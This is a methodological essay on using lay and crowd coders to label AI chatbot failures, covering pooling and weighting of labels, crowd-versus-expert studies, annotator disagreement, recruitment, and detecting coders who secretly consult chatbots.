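There are good reasons to expect the last column when lay people judge AI output. All the coders read the same text, so fluent, confident writing can mislead all of them. In the early pilots of *How2Everything*, many annotators missed indisputable failures because the procedures read smoothly. Lay coders also share gaps in knowledge, as with the invented court cases, and if they look a case up, they may all find the same web page.

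Instructions can also lead coders to make the same error. Five people given an ambiguous definition may all misread it in the same way, and their agreement will make the definition look clear. In Kumar and colleagues' study, the crowd rated empathic conversations more generously than the experts did, and it seems to have shared a habit of judgement. Averaging removes errors that differ between raters, but it can't remove a leniency that most of them share.

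*The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on data labelling, describes two further pressures that make labels more alike without making them more accurate. Coders who check labels suggested by a machine tend to confirm the plausible ones, because disagreeing takes more work. Paid workers who fear losing their fee try to guess what the person paying them wants.

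Recruiting more people of the same kind does not correct errors that most coders share, but changing what they know can. For example, if most coders misjudge the dose of fever syrup in a chatbot's answer, most will get it right once everyone has the medicine's leaflet, and a majority vote will then favour the correct judgement.

### Pooling what coders find

Voting suits a question that every coder has answered, such as whether an AI's answer contradicts a document. It is less suitable when coders search a text for anything wrong, because a coder who marks nothing may have missed the error. Researchers can instead count an error if any coder found it.

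Suppose each coder spots a given error with probability 0.32, which is about the recall of the Yandex assessors who saw one translation at a time. The chance that five independent coders all miss it is 0.68⁵, or 0.145, so at least one finds it about 85% of the time. Using more coders also produces more false alarms. If each coder wrongly flags 5% of error-free answers, the five together will flag 23% of those answers.

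For 1,000 answers, of which 100 contain an error, the expected results are:

| An answer counts as an error if | Errors found (of 100) | False alarms (of 900) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a single coder, working alone, flags it | 32 | 45 |
| at least one of five flags it | 85 | 204 |
| at least two of five flag it | 51 | 20 |
| at least three of five flag it | 19 | 1 |

The majority rule in the last row finds fewer errors than a single coder. When coders' main mistake is missing errors, requiring three to notice the same one discards most of what they found. Requiring two is a reasonable compromise here because it finds more errors than a single coder does, with fewer than half as many false alarms.

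The "at least one" rule is better still if a project can add a second stage. A specialist could check the 289 flagged answers instead of reading all 1,000, and would confirm up to 85 of the 100 errors. It helps that confirming an error is often much easier than finding it, as with the legal answers whose cited cases contradicted them.

The 85% figure also assumes that coders miss errors independently. If half the errors are invisible to lay readers and each coder finds each of the others with probability 0.64, a single coder's recall is still 0.32. But five coders together find only about 50% of the errors, and a hundred coders would do no better.

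### Weighting coders without an answer key

A majority vote counts a careless coder as much as a careful one. If researchers knew each coder's error rates, they could give more weight to the better coders. In 1979 the statisticians Dawid and Skene published a method that estimates the error rates and the correct labels together from the coders' labels alone, without reference labels.

The method starts with provisional labels, such as those from a majority vote. It compares each coder's labels with these to estimate how often the coder misses a failure and how often they flag an answer that is fine. It then recalculates how likely each answer is to be a failure, giving more weight to coders who seem accurate. The improved labels are used to re-estimate the error rates, and the steps repeat until the estimates stop changing.

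A simplified example shows how the coders' labels can be enough to indicate who is most accurate. Ana, Ben and Cara label a large set of answers, half of which are failures. The example assumes that each coder is as likely to miss a failure as to raise a false alarm, and that their mistakes are independent. Ana agrees with each of the others on 66% of answers, while Ben and Cara agree with each other on 58%, which suggests that Ana is the most accurate.

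To put a number on it, let each coder's skill be twice their accuracy minus one, so that guessing scores 0 and perfection scores 1. Under these assumptions, the product of two coders' skills equals twice their rate of agreement minus one:

- Ana × Ben = 0.32
- Ana × Cara = 0.32
- Ben × Cara = 0.16

Multiplying the first two and dividing by the last gives 0.64, the square of Ana's skill, so her skill is 0.8 and her accuracy is 90%. Ben and Cara each have a skill of 0.4 and an accuracy of 70%.

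These estimates can overturn a majority. Suppose Ana calls an answer a failure and the other two coders call it fine. Ana's label multiplies the odds of a failure by 9 (0.9 / 0.1), and each of the other labels multiplies them by 3/7 (0.3 / 0.7). If the odds start even, they end at about 1.65 to 1, or a 62% chance that Ana is right.

The same agreement rates would also fit a group in which Ana was right 10% of the time and the others 30%, so the method has to assume that the coders are mostly better than chance. Shared mistakes can also distort the estimates. Suppose the three have the same accuracies as before, but Ben and Cara tend to be misled by the same answers, so that they now agree with each other 90% of the time. Ana still agrees with each of them 66% of the time. The calculation now gives Ben and Cara an accuracy of about 95% each and Ana 68%. It overrates Ben and Cara because they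 make the same mistakes, and underrates Ana, the one coder who recognizes the misleading answers.

Snow, O'Connor and colleagues (2008), in *Cheap and Fast — But is it Good?*, used a related model but estimated each worker's error rates from a small number of expert-labelled examples. This raised accuracy over a simple majority vote by an average of 4.0 percentage points on one task and 3.4 on another. They also cite a review of similar models in medical diagnosis that emphasised the importance of a gold standard. This seems right for failure coding too, because a few dozen answers labelled by a specialist can show that Ben and Cara make the same mistakes, which their own labels could not show, however many they produced.

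### Pooled lay coders against experts

Snow and colleagues ran the classic test of whether a group of lay people can replace an expert. They paid anonymous workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to repeat five language tasks that experts had already done. Ten workers labelled each item, and the 21,690 labels cost $25.82.

In one task, workers rated how strongly 100 news headlines expressed each of six emotions. A single worker's ratings correlated with the experts' at 0.42 on average, while a single expert's ratings correlated with the other experts' at 0.58. When ten workers' ratings were averaged, the correlation rose to 0.67. It took about four workers to match one expert overall, but the number varied by emotion. Two were enough for anger and nine were needed for surprise, while ten fell slightly short for fear. The comparison slightly favors the workers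 because it sets an average of several people against a single expert, and averaging experts' ratings would have raised their correlation too.

The other tasks had similar results. When workers judged whether one sentence followed from another, the majority matched the reference labels on 89.7% of pairs, while experts had agreed with each other on 91% to 96% of comparable material. When workers chose which sense of "president" a passage used, the majority matched the reference labels on all but one of 177 passages. That passage was about the Egyptian president visiting Libya, and the reference label wrongly classed him as the head of a company, a label the workers had voted against nine to one.

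Snow and colleagues picked only tasks they thought non-experts would find natural and easy to learn, so most people could be expected to be right more often than not. The results show that pooling works under that condition, but not how many categories of AI failure meet it.

In a political science study, *Crowd-sourced Text Analysis* (2016), Benoit, Conway and colleagues gave the same 18,263 sentences from British party manifestos to crowd workers and to a small group of academics and graduate students. The manifestos came from the three main parties at six elections. Readers decided whether each sentence was about economic policy, social policy or neither. They placed each policy sentence on a five-point scale, from left to right or from liberal to conservative.

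Benoit and colleagues report that the crowd's estimates of the parties' positions were indistinguishable from the experts'. Each position was estimated from many sentences, so mistakes on single sentences could cancel out. This could also help a study estimate how often a chatbot contradicts its sources, but it would not help a hospital that needs to know whether one particular answer was wrong.

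Benoit and colleagues had also made the task easier. The established scheme for coding manifestos has 56 categories, and even experts had applied it inconsistently because the boundaries between many categories were unclear. The researchers thought they could not explain such a scheme clearly to a worldwide crowd, so they replaced it. They say the method needs workers with no systematic bias, and they advise checking for it. Their statistical model, which adjusted for the quality of each worker and the difficulty of each sentence, gave almost the same estimates as simple averaging, so elaborate weighting may not always be worth the effort.

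Volunteers do similar work in astronomy. Radio Galaxy Zoo EMU asks members of the public to classify radio sources whose shapes are too complex for automatic methods. They mark which patches of radio emission belong together, find the galaxy that produced them and add simple tags such as "bent" or "hourglass". The astronomers had reduced a list of 22 descriptive terms to about ten tags. The first phase covered 6,230 sources, and *Radio Galaxy Zoo EMU* (Vardoulaki, Tang and colleagues, 2025) reports 97,000 classifications by more than 2,500 volunteers. It also reports, as a preliminary finding, that the volunteers' combined accuracy approaches that of an expert consensus once enough people have classified a source, but it gives no accuracy figure.

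Radio galaxies are easier to classify than chatbot answers in one respect. A bent galaxy may be faint or ambiguous, but nothing has shaped it to look like a straight one. Developers, however, train language models to produce text that people find helpful and convincing, so a wrong answer is likely to resemble a right one.

### When disagreement is the finding

Benoit and colleagues compare their method to Francis Galton's observation that when visitors to a fair guessed the weight of an ox, the average of their guesses was very close to the truth. The researchers add that they care about the ox's weight, not how different people judge it. For some AI failures, however, a study should find out how different people judge them.

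Munir and colleagues argue that researchers have dismissed too much disagreement as noise. If two coders in a group of ten use wheelchairs, and both find a chatbot's reply patronising while the other eight do not, a majority vote will always discard their judgement. Agreement coefficients make this worse, in their view, because the easiest way to raise one is to remove the coders who dissent. When one study in their review changed the make-up of a simulated jury, 14% of its verdicts on toxic comments changed.

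For *DisaBench*, Kim, Tanase and Mallon (2026) at Microsoft worked with disabled people to define 12 categories of harm from language models, such as pity, stereotyping and physically dangerous advice. One model had told a blind user to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg was done. Four annotators with personal experience of disability then labelled 525 responses from three models as harmful or safe, with two annotators per response.

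The two annotators disagreed on 143 responses (27%), and κ averaged 0.31. Agreement was highest for physical harm and stereotyping, and lowest for pity (0.09) and erasure, or ignoring a disability where it matters (0.18). Kim and colleagues conclude that disabled people disagree about what counts as harmful pity. They reject vague guidelines as the explanation because the same guidelines produced agreement on the clear-cut categories.

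That argument is weaker than it looks, because guidelines can be clear about hot pans and vague about pity. The κ for pity is also uncertain, because it rests on only 33 responses to 11 prompts. The share of disputed responses was highest, at 33%, in two other categories, advice about identity and denial of rights. Pity and erasure probably had a lower κ because their labels were more lopsided, which also makes κ low for rare failures.

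Another part of the study gives better evidence of differing standards. All four annotators rated how harmful each prompt was on a five-point scale. One annotator's median rating was 2 and another's was 4, but they ranked the categories in almost exactly the same order. They seem to have understood the categories the same way but differed in how strict they were. Each annotator also gave the highest ratings to categories close to their own experience of disability. But there were only four annotators, and three of them were the study's authors.

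The 143 disputes also show how much a tie-breaker can matter. A fifth person, an expert in provoking failures from AI systems who did not have a disability, judged 57 of the disputed responses harmful and 86 safe, which put the overall rate of harm at 23.6%. That figure alone doesn't show that the rate could have ranged from about 13%, if this person had judged every disputed response safe, to 40%, if they had judged every one harmful.

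*ModelCitizens* (Suvarna, Chance and colleagues, 2025) recruited 828 Americans to rate 6,822 machine-generated posts about eight groups, such as Muslims, women and Latinos. Three members of the group and three outsiders rated how toxic each post would be to that group. Insiders and outsiders disagreed on 27.5% of posts.

The outsiders rated posts about Black people, LGBTQ+ people and women as more toxic than insiders did, and posts about Asian people as less toxic. Researchers could not correct for this with a single adjustment, because lowering the outsiders' ratings to match those of insiders for the first three groups would make the labels for posts about Asian people worse.

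Some of the 27.5% reflects general disagreement among raters rather than group membership. Krippendorff's α ranged from 0.30 to 0.47 depending on which group the posts were about, so raters disagreed often, and two sets of three insiders would also reach different verdicts on many posts. The share due to membership is the amount by which disagreement between insiders and outsiders exceeds disagreement among insiders. That share is unlikely to be zero, because Suvarna and colleagues found statistically significant differences between the two sets of ratings.

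### Mistakes and differing standards

Some disagreement is still error. If one coder says the chatbot gave the right deadline for cancelling a hotel room and another says it was a day late, one of them has miscounted, and treating both labels as valid perspectives would not help the traveller. Even Munir and colleagues, who sharply criticise the idea of a single true label, cite evidence that people with relevant personal experience label more accurately than paid crowd workers. That claim makes sense only if some labels are better than others.

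Researchers can check whether coders disagree through carelessness or for a more lasting reason by having them label some of the same answers again a few weeks later. Suppose two coders apply the same standard, but each carelessly gets 10% of yes/no labels wrong by that standard. They will disagree with each other on 18% of answers (2 × 0.1 × 0.9), and each will also disagree with their own earlier labels on 18%. So if coders contradict themselves as often as they contradict each other, carelessness is enough to explain the disagreement. If two coders disagree on 30% of answers but each changes only 5% of their own labels, they differ in some more lasting way, such as in the standards they apply.

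That lasting difference could still be an error. Someone who thinks "48 hours before arrival" means two calendar days, whatever the time of arrival, will make the same mistake every time. Asking coders for a short reason helps tell errors from differences in judgement. Anyone can check "The policy says two days" against the policy. "It talks to her as if she were a child" is a judgement about tone, and a coder who disagrees with it hasn't necessarily misread anything. Reasons can also expose a gap in the codebook, as when the Hausa raters turned out to differ over whether a garbled reply to an emergency was harmful. People sometimes make up a reason after choosing a label, so the reasons need checking too.

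Consistent disagreement between groups of coders isn't random, but the pattern alone doesn't show whether the groups apply different standards or one group lacks knowledge. Insiders and outsiders who differ consistently about which posts are toxic may be applying different standards. Lay coders and lawyers would also differ consistently about answers that cite invented court cases, but there the lay coders would be wrong because they lacked legal knowledge. To distinguish these causes, researchers have to examine the coders' reasons and the material they classified.

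If coders disagree because some of them got a fact wrong, researchers should correct the labels. If they disagree because they apply different standards, researchers should publish how the labels were distributed and who gave them, since a single label would hide the disagreement. A label such as "harmful" may mix questions of fact with questions of standards, in which case researchers would have to split it into separate labels first.

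### More coders or more answers

A budget for 1,000 labels could pay for one label on each of 1,000 answers or 20 labels on each of 50 answers. Researchers at Google and the Rochester Institute of Technology used simulations to test which works better for comparing two AI models. This differs from choosing the number of coders for a reliability study, which aims to measure the coders.

Pandita, Korn and colleagues (2025), in *Forest vs Tree*, built a simulator that imitates the spread of human responses in real datasets. It generates simulated labels from human raters and two models. Model A's responses follow the same pattern as the humans', while model B's are partly random. The researchers checked how many labels it took to show, with statistical significance, that A was closer to the humans. They scored the models with four metrics, including accuracy and total variation. Accuracy is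 how often a model's most common response matched the raters'. Total variation is how far the distribution of a model's responses differed from that of the raters' responses.

The table covers two metrics, accuracy (the majority label) and total variation (the range of responses). For each, it shows the smallest total number of labels that was enough and the number of raters per item that gave the clearest result at that total. Model B's responses were 30% noise in all cases.

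| Material | Majority label: total labels | Raters per item | Range of responses: total labels | Raters per item |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Toxicity of social media comments | 2,500 | 1 | 1,000 | 120 |
| Safety of chatbot conversations | 1,000 | 1 | 500 | 80 |
| Offensiveness, judged in 21 countries | 2,500 | 2 | 1,000 | 140 |
| Tweets about jobs, 5 categories | 250 | 1 | 250 | 40 |
| Tweets about jobs, 12 categories | 500 | 100 | 250 | 240 |

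One or two raters per item were best for finding the majority label in four of the five datasets, so the money was better spent on more items. Many raters per item were best for capturing the range of responses. Korn and Welty (2026) conclude in *Building better AI benchmarks*, a summary for Google, that the usual one to five raters per item are often too few, and that more than ten are often necessary to capture differences of opinion. They also conclude that about 1,000 labels can be enough if researchers divide them well.

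On the right-hand side of the table, 80 raters per item and 500 labels leave room for only about six conversations, and the last row describes 240 people labelling a single tweet. Six conversations can't represent the ways a chatbot fails, though samples this small may be enough to detect a difference between two simulated models. The best number of raters also depended on the statistic. When Pandita and colleagues looked for the narrowest confidence interval instead of the clearest significance test, the best number for the range of responses was between one and eight. They have not tested their recommendations on newly collected data because, they say, collecting it was beyond their budget.

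The total of 1,000 labels is probably also optimistic, because the simulator treated every label as coming from a new person. In practice, each rater labels many items and brings the same habits to all of them. In *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling*, Pandita, Welty and colleagues (2026) accounted for this when they redrew labels from real datasets. In the toxicity data, where the same raters had labelled batches of 20 comments, the number of labels needed to compare models by the majority label rose from 500 to 2,500.

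For a study of AI failures, the simulations support dividing the budget differently for different categories. Checking whether answers contradict a leaflet calls for many answers with a few coders each, while judging whether a reply is demeaning calls for many raters, including people like those it was written for. But the simulations don't account for misunderstandings that raters share, because they define the better model as the one that responds more like the raters. If most raters thought an invented court case was real, a model that also treated it as real would be rated better.

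## How to recruit coders and design a study that tests them

The claim that anyone can classify AI failures covers every adult, including people who read slowly or have never used a chatbot. To test it, researchers would need something close to a random sample of adults, and they could not drop people who did badly. The narrower claim that trained volunteers can classify AI failures covers only people who choose to take part and finish the training, so researchers can test it with volunteers as long as they report how many dropped out.

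An organisation that wants to open its evaluation to the public mostly needs to test the second claim, because it will only work with people who choose to take part. The claim should also name the material, the category and the standard of comparison. For example, it could be that after two hours of training, adults with no technical or clinical training can tell whether a chatbot has misreported a medicine leaflet about as well as software engineers can.

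### Where coders come from

Paid platforms such as Prolific and Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk) are the quickest source of lay coders, but their workers are not a cross-section of the public. *Hybrid Panels* (2026), a German survey study, describes people recruited through Prolific as likely to be young, left-leaning and highly educated. Prolific workers also use AI a lot. In a July 2026 survey of 2,500 of them, reported in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026), about 63% said they used ChatGPT at least weekly. In a March 2026 Ipsos survey of American adults, 31% had used it in the past week. The gap is large, though the comparison is rough because most of the Prolific workers lived in Britain and the questions differed.

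Students are easy to train in person and contact again, but they are similar in age and education. *Data quality in online human-subjects research* (Douglas, Ewell and Brauer, 2023) found that paid participants from the online platforms Prolific and CloudResearch were more likely than undergraduates to pass attention checks and follow instructions. Students' department also matters, because computing students are not lay coders.

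Self-selection is a bigger problem for open calls on forums. Suppose 10,000 people read a forum where researchers post "Help us find AI's mistakes", and 1,000 of them have a grievance against a chatbot or a habit of collecting its errors. If 10% of those people and 0.5% of everyone else reply, the researchers get 100 coders from the first group and 45 from the second, so a tenth of the readers supply more than two-thirds of the coders. Beyer, who made a taxonomy of Claude's mistakes, is the sort of person who would reply. Such people may be unusually good at spotting failures, or may see failures where there are none, but they are unlikely to be typical non-specialists.

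Who volunteers also depends on the task. *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations* (Abbas, Waggoner and Olive, 2025) describes volunteer groups that spend five weeks adding tests of AI systems to a public collection, with one manager for every five to ten volunteers. Anyone may contribute, but the work is programming, so the volunteers are engineers.

Professional networks are best for finding specialists. Velutharambath, Wührl and colleagues used a mailing list for language researchers to ask about crowd workers who rely on language models, in *Call for participation in a research survey on collecting data*. The list suited their purpose because it reaches people who know the problem. But researchers who have encountered the problem are more likely to reply, so the answers could not show how common it is.

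Community organisations, such as tenants' associations and patients' groups, can reach people who would never join a paid platform. Their members may also be the people who will act on the results, which Krippendorff considers an advantage in a coder. But members often know one another and share opinions, so ten coders from one group may provide less independent evidence than ten strangers.

| Source | Who is likely to come | Who is likely to stay | Whom the result describes |
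| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Paid platform | Experienced online workers, many of them regular AI users | Most people, if the pay is fair | Paid online coders |
| Student pool | Young people in higher education | Those who need the course credit | Students in similar courses |
| Open call | People already interested in AI's mistakes | The keenest | Motivated volunteers |
| Professional network | Specialists with an interest in the topic | Those whose employers allow the time | Interested members of that profession |
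| Community organisation | People with a shared problem or neighbourhood | Those who trust the organiser | Members of similar groups |

The columns on who comes and who stays are based partly on informed guesses, because nobody seems to have compared all five sources on a failure-coding task. Recruiting lay coders from two of them would at least show whether the source makes a difference.

Researchers can reduce self-selection by describing the task blandly in the advertisement. "Read conversations and answer questions about them: three hours, $45" will attract fewer enthusiasts than a call about AI's mistakes. Researchers then have to explain in the consent form what the conversations are, and they can count how many people withdraw after reading it.

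### Measuring who is a specialist

Screening questions should ask about facts: whether someone has ever written code for pay, taken a course in programming or machine learning, or worked in the field the material covers. "Are you technical?" is a poor screening question because a teacher who builds spreadsheets might say yes and a data analyst might say no. Researchers should also record hours of AI use and annotation experience, which do not disqualify a lay coder but may affect the results.

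People can misreport their background to get into a paid study. *Technostress in the Age of AI* (2026) recruited software professionals partly through Prolific, whose screening relies mostly on workers' own answers, so the researchers also checked each person's role, years of experience and use of AI themselves. In a study of lay coders, a programmer might instead hide their job to qualify. Researchers can ask about background among other questions, without saying which answers qualify, and ask again after the coding, when the answer has no consequences.

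A study can help readers see how unusual its coders are by asking them two questions from national surveys. These are the Ipsos question about which AI services people used in the past week and the Pew Research Center (2026) question about how much people have heard or read about AI. In February 2026, 48% of American adults answered "a lot" to the Pew question. If 90% of a study's American lay coders gave that answer, readers would know not to treat them as typical.

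Many researchers also screen by approval rate, the share of a worker's past submissions that researchers accepted. Sehgal and colleagues found that researchers had accepted 99.7% of ordinary submissions, so a 98% cut-off can't distinguish much among most workers. Requiring hundreds of past submissions is stricter, but it limits the sample to people practised at online studies.

### What a qualification test does to the result

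Strict qualifying tests improve the quality of the labels, but the results then describe only the people who passed. Suppose 100 lay people finish the training, and 20 of them would label 90% of answers correctly, 50 would label 75% correctly and 30 would label 60% correctly. Their average accuracy is 73.5%. If 80% of the best group, 20% of the middle group and none of the weakest group pass a strict test, 26 people remain, with an average accuracy of about 84%. The average rises by more than ten points only because the test excludes most of the less accurate coders.

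An average of 84% would fairly describe what a project could expect from coders selected in the same way. It would not support the claim that lay people can do the task after training, because about three-quarters of them failed the test. Scarecrow's results have this limit because they come only from workers who passed its exam.

Researchers can also select participants before the main study. Celebi, Exley and colleagues (2026), in *The Collection of High-Quality Online Data*, recommend recruiting widely for a first study and inviting only the "high quality" participants to the second. This is sensible for researchers who need careful answers about something else. If they are studying how careful ordinary people are, the result that matters is in the first study, before anyone has been excluded.

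An unsupervised test may also favour people who cheat. *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences* (Asher, Gold and colleagues, 2026) examined typing records from 928 participants in three Prolific studies. About 9% of participants had submitted text they could not have typed, which is consistent with help from AI or another person. This group outscored the others by up to 1.5 standard deviations. If 9% of applicants for a coding job had an advantage of 1.5 standard deviations and the test admitted the top fifth, they would make up about 31% of those who passed, assuming both groups' scores follow a bell curve of the same width.

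A study of lay people's abilities should therefore give everyone the test but let them all continue, whatever their score. The researchers can report the result for the whole group first and then for those who would have passed at various cutoffs. This also shows whether the test predicts good coding.

### Pay, attention and working conditions

Paying coders by the item rewards haste, and in translation the people who took longest tended to find the most errors. Paying by the hour removes that incentive if researchers cap the hours and record the time. Xu and Malkin (2026), in *A Penny for Your Prompts*, paid $15 an hour for a short survey. Researchers should also pay everyone who takes the training, including those who do badly, since unpaid training would drive out people who can't spare the time. A bonus for agreeing with the majority would encourage coders to guess what others will say.

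Lay coders and specialists may need different hourly rates, because few pharmacists would work for $15 an hour. Researchers can still give both groups the same time, layout and instructions. This matters because, in the Yandex comparison, the layout made more difference than the coders' profession.

A language model can pass a traditional attention check, which tells people to choose a particular option. Xu and Malkin instead asked open questions, including "What's the shape of a red ball?" Of the people they suspected of using a language model, 80% called the ball a sphere or spherical, while 69% of the others called it round or a circle. Answering "sphere" suggests model use but doesn't prove it, since plenty of people know the word. In failure coding, showing coders a few items twice is a more natural check. Researchers should decide in advance on the rules for removing people, avoid removing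 anyone merely for disagreeing with the majority, and report the results with and without those removed.

Blinding, or masking, means withholding information that could sway a judgement. Coders should not know which company's model wrote an answer, what the reference label is or what other coders chose. If they know that an answer came from an older model, they may look harder for mistakes. *Validity and Transparency in Quantifying Open-Ended Data* (Conry-Murray, Waltzer and colleagues, 2024), a set of guidelines for coding in psychology, points out that some judgements need context that blinding would remove, so researchers should report what they withheld.

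Some AI failures, such as a chatbot encouraging self-harm, are distressing to read. Conry-Murray and colleagues recommend building in breaks for sensitive material. Researchers should also describe the worst content before people consent, and let coders skip items without losing pay. They should report who skipped which items, because if the people most affected by a topic skip it, the labels will underrepresent their judgments.

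Consent should also cover any monitoring. Xu and Malkin told participants that they would record typing, clicks and mouse movements. The *Detect and Prevent AI in Online Surveys Guide*, from the university WU Vienna, advises keeping only patterns, such as whether someone typed or pasted, and never sensitive content. Coders should also know whether the researchers will publish their individual labels, since the only radiologist in a study, for example, may be easy to identify.

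Volunteers may reasonably want credit, and offering to name them in the acknowledgements is fairly safe if the offer doesn't depend on their scores. But making them co-authors of the study that tests them gives them the kind of stake in the result that Krippendorff warns against.

### When coders consult a chatbot

If lay coders paste the material into a chatbot and copy its labels, the study measures the chatbot instead of the coders, and its results may look better. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), crowd workers and language models applied the same codebook. The researchers had disabled copying and pasting, but the crowd workers still agreed less with the study's human coders than the models did. A crowd worker who copied a model's labels might therefore have looked like one of the better coders.

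Copying also inflates agreement. Suppose 20 coders each judge 80% of answers correctly, half the answers are failures and the coders' mistakes are independent. The average κ between pairs is 0.36. Now suppose ten of them copy their labels from the same chatbot, which is also right 80% of the time and whose mistakes are independent of the other coders' mistakes. Those ten agree perfectly, so the average κ for the whole group rises to 0.51. If all 20 copied, κ would be 1. Accuracy is 80% in all three cases.

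Asking a model to check answers is especially a problem when coders are classifying chatbot output, because the model may repeat a mistake that it or a closely related model made.

Estimates of how common this is vary widely, partly because they count different things. Sehgal and colleagues made the only direct observations, by matching the donated ChatGPT histories of 408 weekly users with records of their Prolific work. In *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers*, Gordon, Rothschild and colleagues (2026) checked 5,200 respondents from ten platforms for software that completes whole surveys by itself.

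| What the researchers counted | Where and when | Share | Study |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Submissions made with ChatGPT's help | Prolific, December 2022 to February 2026 | 1% | Sehgal and colleagues |
| Weekly ChatGPT users who had ever used it on a study | Same | 68% | Sehgal and colleagues |
| People with suspected AI-written answers | Prolific, summer 2025 | 8% | Xu and Malkin |
| Same | MTurk, summer 2025 | 84% | Xu and Malkin |
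| People with text they could not have typed | Prolific, May to July 2025 | 9% | Asher and colleagues |
| Responses flagged as automated | MTurk, 2026 | 11–16% | Gordon and colleagues |
| Same | Nine other platforms, 2026 | 1% or less | Gordon and colleagues |

MTurk is clearly unsuitable for now. Sehgal and colleagues' 1% figure for Prolific is reassuring about online research in general but less so about failure coding, because it covers every kind of study, and longer and better-paid submissions were more likely to involve ChatGPT. The figure also leaves out other AI services, which about three-quarters of the 408 workers used more than once a month. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* (Lin, 2026) places text-heavy tasks at the highest risk. Reading a chatbot's long answer for mistakes is such a task, and a chatbot is an obvious source of help with it.

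The risk also varies between workers, since 21 of the 408 made 64% of the submissions that involved ChatGPT. A small study might recruit none of these workers, or two or three whose labels would all be unusable.

The figures for automated respondents are disputed. Prolific funded the study and built the detection tool. Sean Westwood, a political scientist who has shown that AI can complete surveys undetected, told Retraction Watch in *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* that outsiders can't verify the claims because Prolific has not let them use the tool. The participants also had high approval ratings. Still, it is plausible that, as Gordon and colleagues found, differences in the quality of human answers between types of platform had a much larger effect than automated responses did.

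### Countermeasures

No single countermeasure is enough, and some that work for surveys work poorly for coding. Most detectors check for pasted text, but coders usually answer by clicking. About half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved choices, ratings or other fixed answers, and Prolific's detector for AI-assisted answers screens only open questions. A coder can also photograph the screen with a phone. *The prospect of a fair outcome triggers prosocial behaviour* (2026), an online experiment, relied on a comprehension test to keep out bots but acknowledges that people asking a chatbot on a second device are much harder to detect.

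Asking people not to use AI takes almost no effort. When Xu and Malkin did so on Prolific, the number of suspected users fell from four in 50 to none in 50, although a difference that small could be chance. Asking people afterwards whether they used AI is less informative. None of Xu and Malkin's 150 Prolific participants admitted it, including those whose copying and pasting had looked suspicious. Workers also have little reason to fear losing pay. Sehgal and colleagues found 60 submissions in which people had used ChatGPT against explicit instructions and researchers had decided whether to pay, and the researchers had paid for all 60.

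Blocking copy and paste can backfire. On MTurk, Xu and Malkin estimated that at least 27.5% of participants still used a language model, while 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question. They recommend leaving copying enabled and recording it. *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (Rilla, Werner and colleagues, 2025) describes a Prolific pilot in which 45% of participants copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. In the main study, the researchers blocked copying, added hidden instructions that only software would read, and took other measures. Only 4.7% of participants tried to copy or paste, but several who appeared legitimate still submitted identical nonsense.

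Failure coding allows a check for chatbot use that ordinary surveys don't. Before the study, researchers can give the items to several popular chatbots and record each one's wrong labels. A coder who repeats one chatbot's odd mistakes far more often than other coders do has probably consulted it. The check works only if the researchers try the models that coders use. It could also wrongly implicate someone who finds the same answers misleading, so it should prompt a closer look rather than automatic removal.

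Supervision is the strongest protection against unauthorised help. Coders can work in a room at a library or on a video call with a shared screen. This is expensive and intrusive, but researchers can supervise only some of the coders, such as a random quarter. If the unsupervised coders score much higher or agree with each other much more than the supervised ones, unauthorised help is a likely reason.

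Researchers should not give coders AI-suggested labels either. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 annotators readily adopted a language model's suggested labels, which changed the overall distribution of labels. Language models then scored higher when the researchers evaluated them against those labels.

### How many answers and how many coders

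Suppose two coders agree on 80% of answers and would agree on 50% by chance, so κ is 0.60. A common approximation for the 95% interval is:

κ ± 1.96 × √(observed × (1 − observed)) / ((1 − chance) × √n)

With these values and n answers, the margin is 1.96 × 0.4 / (0.5 × √n), or about 1.57 / √n.

| Answers coded by both | Margin | 95% interval for κ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 50 | ±0.22 | 0.38 to 0.82 |
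| 100 | ±0.16 | 0.44 to 0.76 |
| 200 | ±0.11 | 0.49 to 0.71 |
| 800 | ±0.06 | 0.54 to 0.66 |

With 50 answers, the interval runs from "fair" to "almost perfect" on Landis and Koch's scale. Halving the margin takes four times as many answers. The margin is also wider when failures are rare. If each coder flags only 10% of answers and they agree on 90% of all answers, κ is 0.44, and a fuller calculation gives a margin of about ±0.20 even with 200 answers. Researchers can avoid this by including more failures than the chatbot normally produces, but they then can't use the same sample to estimate how often it fails.

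These intervals describe only the two people who did the coding, not lay coders in general. Suppose half of all lay coders are right 90% of the time and the other half 70%, again with independent mistakes and equal numbers of failures and sound answers. Two of the better coders would have a κ of 0.64, two of the weaker ones 0.16, and a mixed pair 0.32. A study with one pair could produce any of these three values, and having that pair code thousands more answers would only make the estimate for that pair more precise.

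Researchers therefore have to sample coders as well as answers. If lay coders' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the average accuracy of two coders has a margin of error of about ±14 points as an estimate of the population average. With 20 coders the margin is about ±4 points, and with 80 it is about ±2. The analysis should account for variation among answers as well as coders, since a different set of answers would also have changed the result somewhat.

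Repeating the study with new people directly tests whether the coders are replaceable. *Ensuring Reliable Participation in Subjective Video Quality Tests Across Platforms* (2025) ran the same rating tests five times on MTurk and five times on Prolific, with a separate group of people each time. The average ratings for each clip correlated at 0.94 between the platforms. This correlation is between group averages, which can be stable even when individual raters differ a lot, but repeating the study this way would suit failure coding well.

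### One test on fresh material

Coders need practice, and researchers often calculate κ during this training to check whether the codebook works. The κ they publish should come from a later test of the frozen codebook, on answers that nobody has discussed. If two coders argued about an answer in training, their later agreement on it may come from that discussion rather than from the codebook.

Repeating the test until the coders pass also inflates the reported κ. The two coders whose true κ is 0.60 have about a 19% chance of reaching a target of 0.70 by luck on a sample of 50 answers. If they take five separate tests and the researchers report the best result, the chance rises to about 65%.

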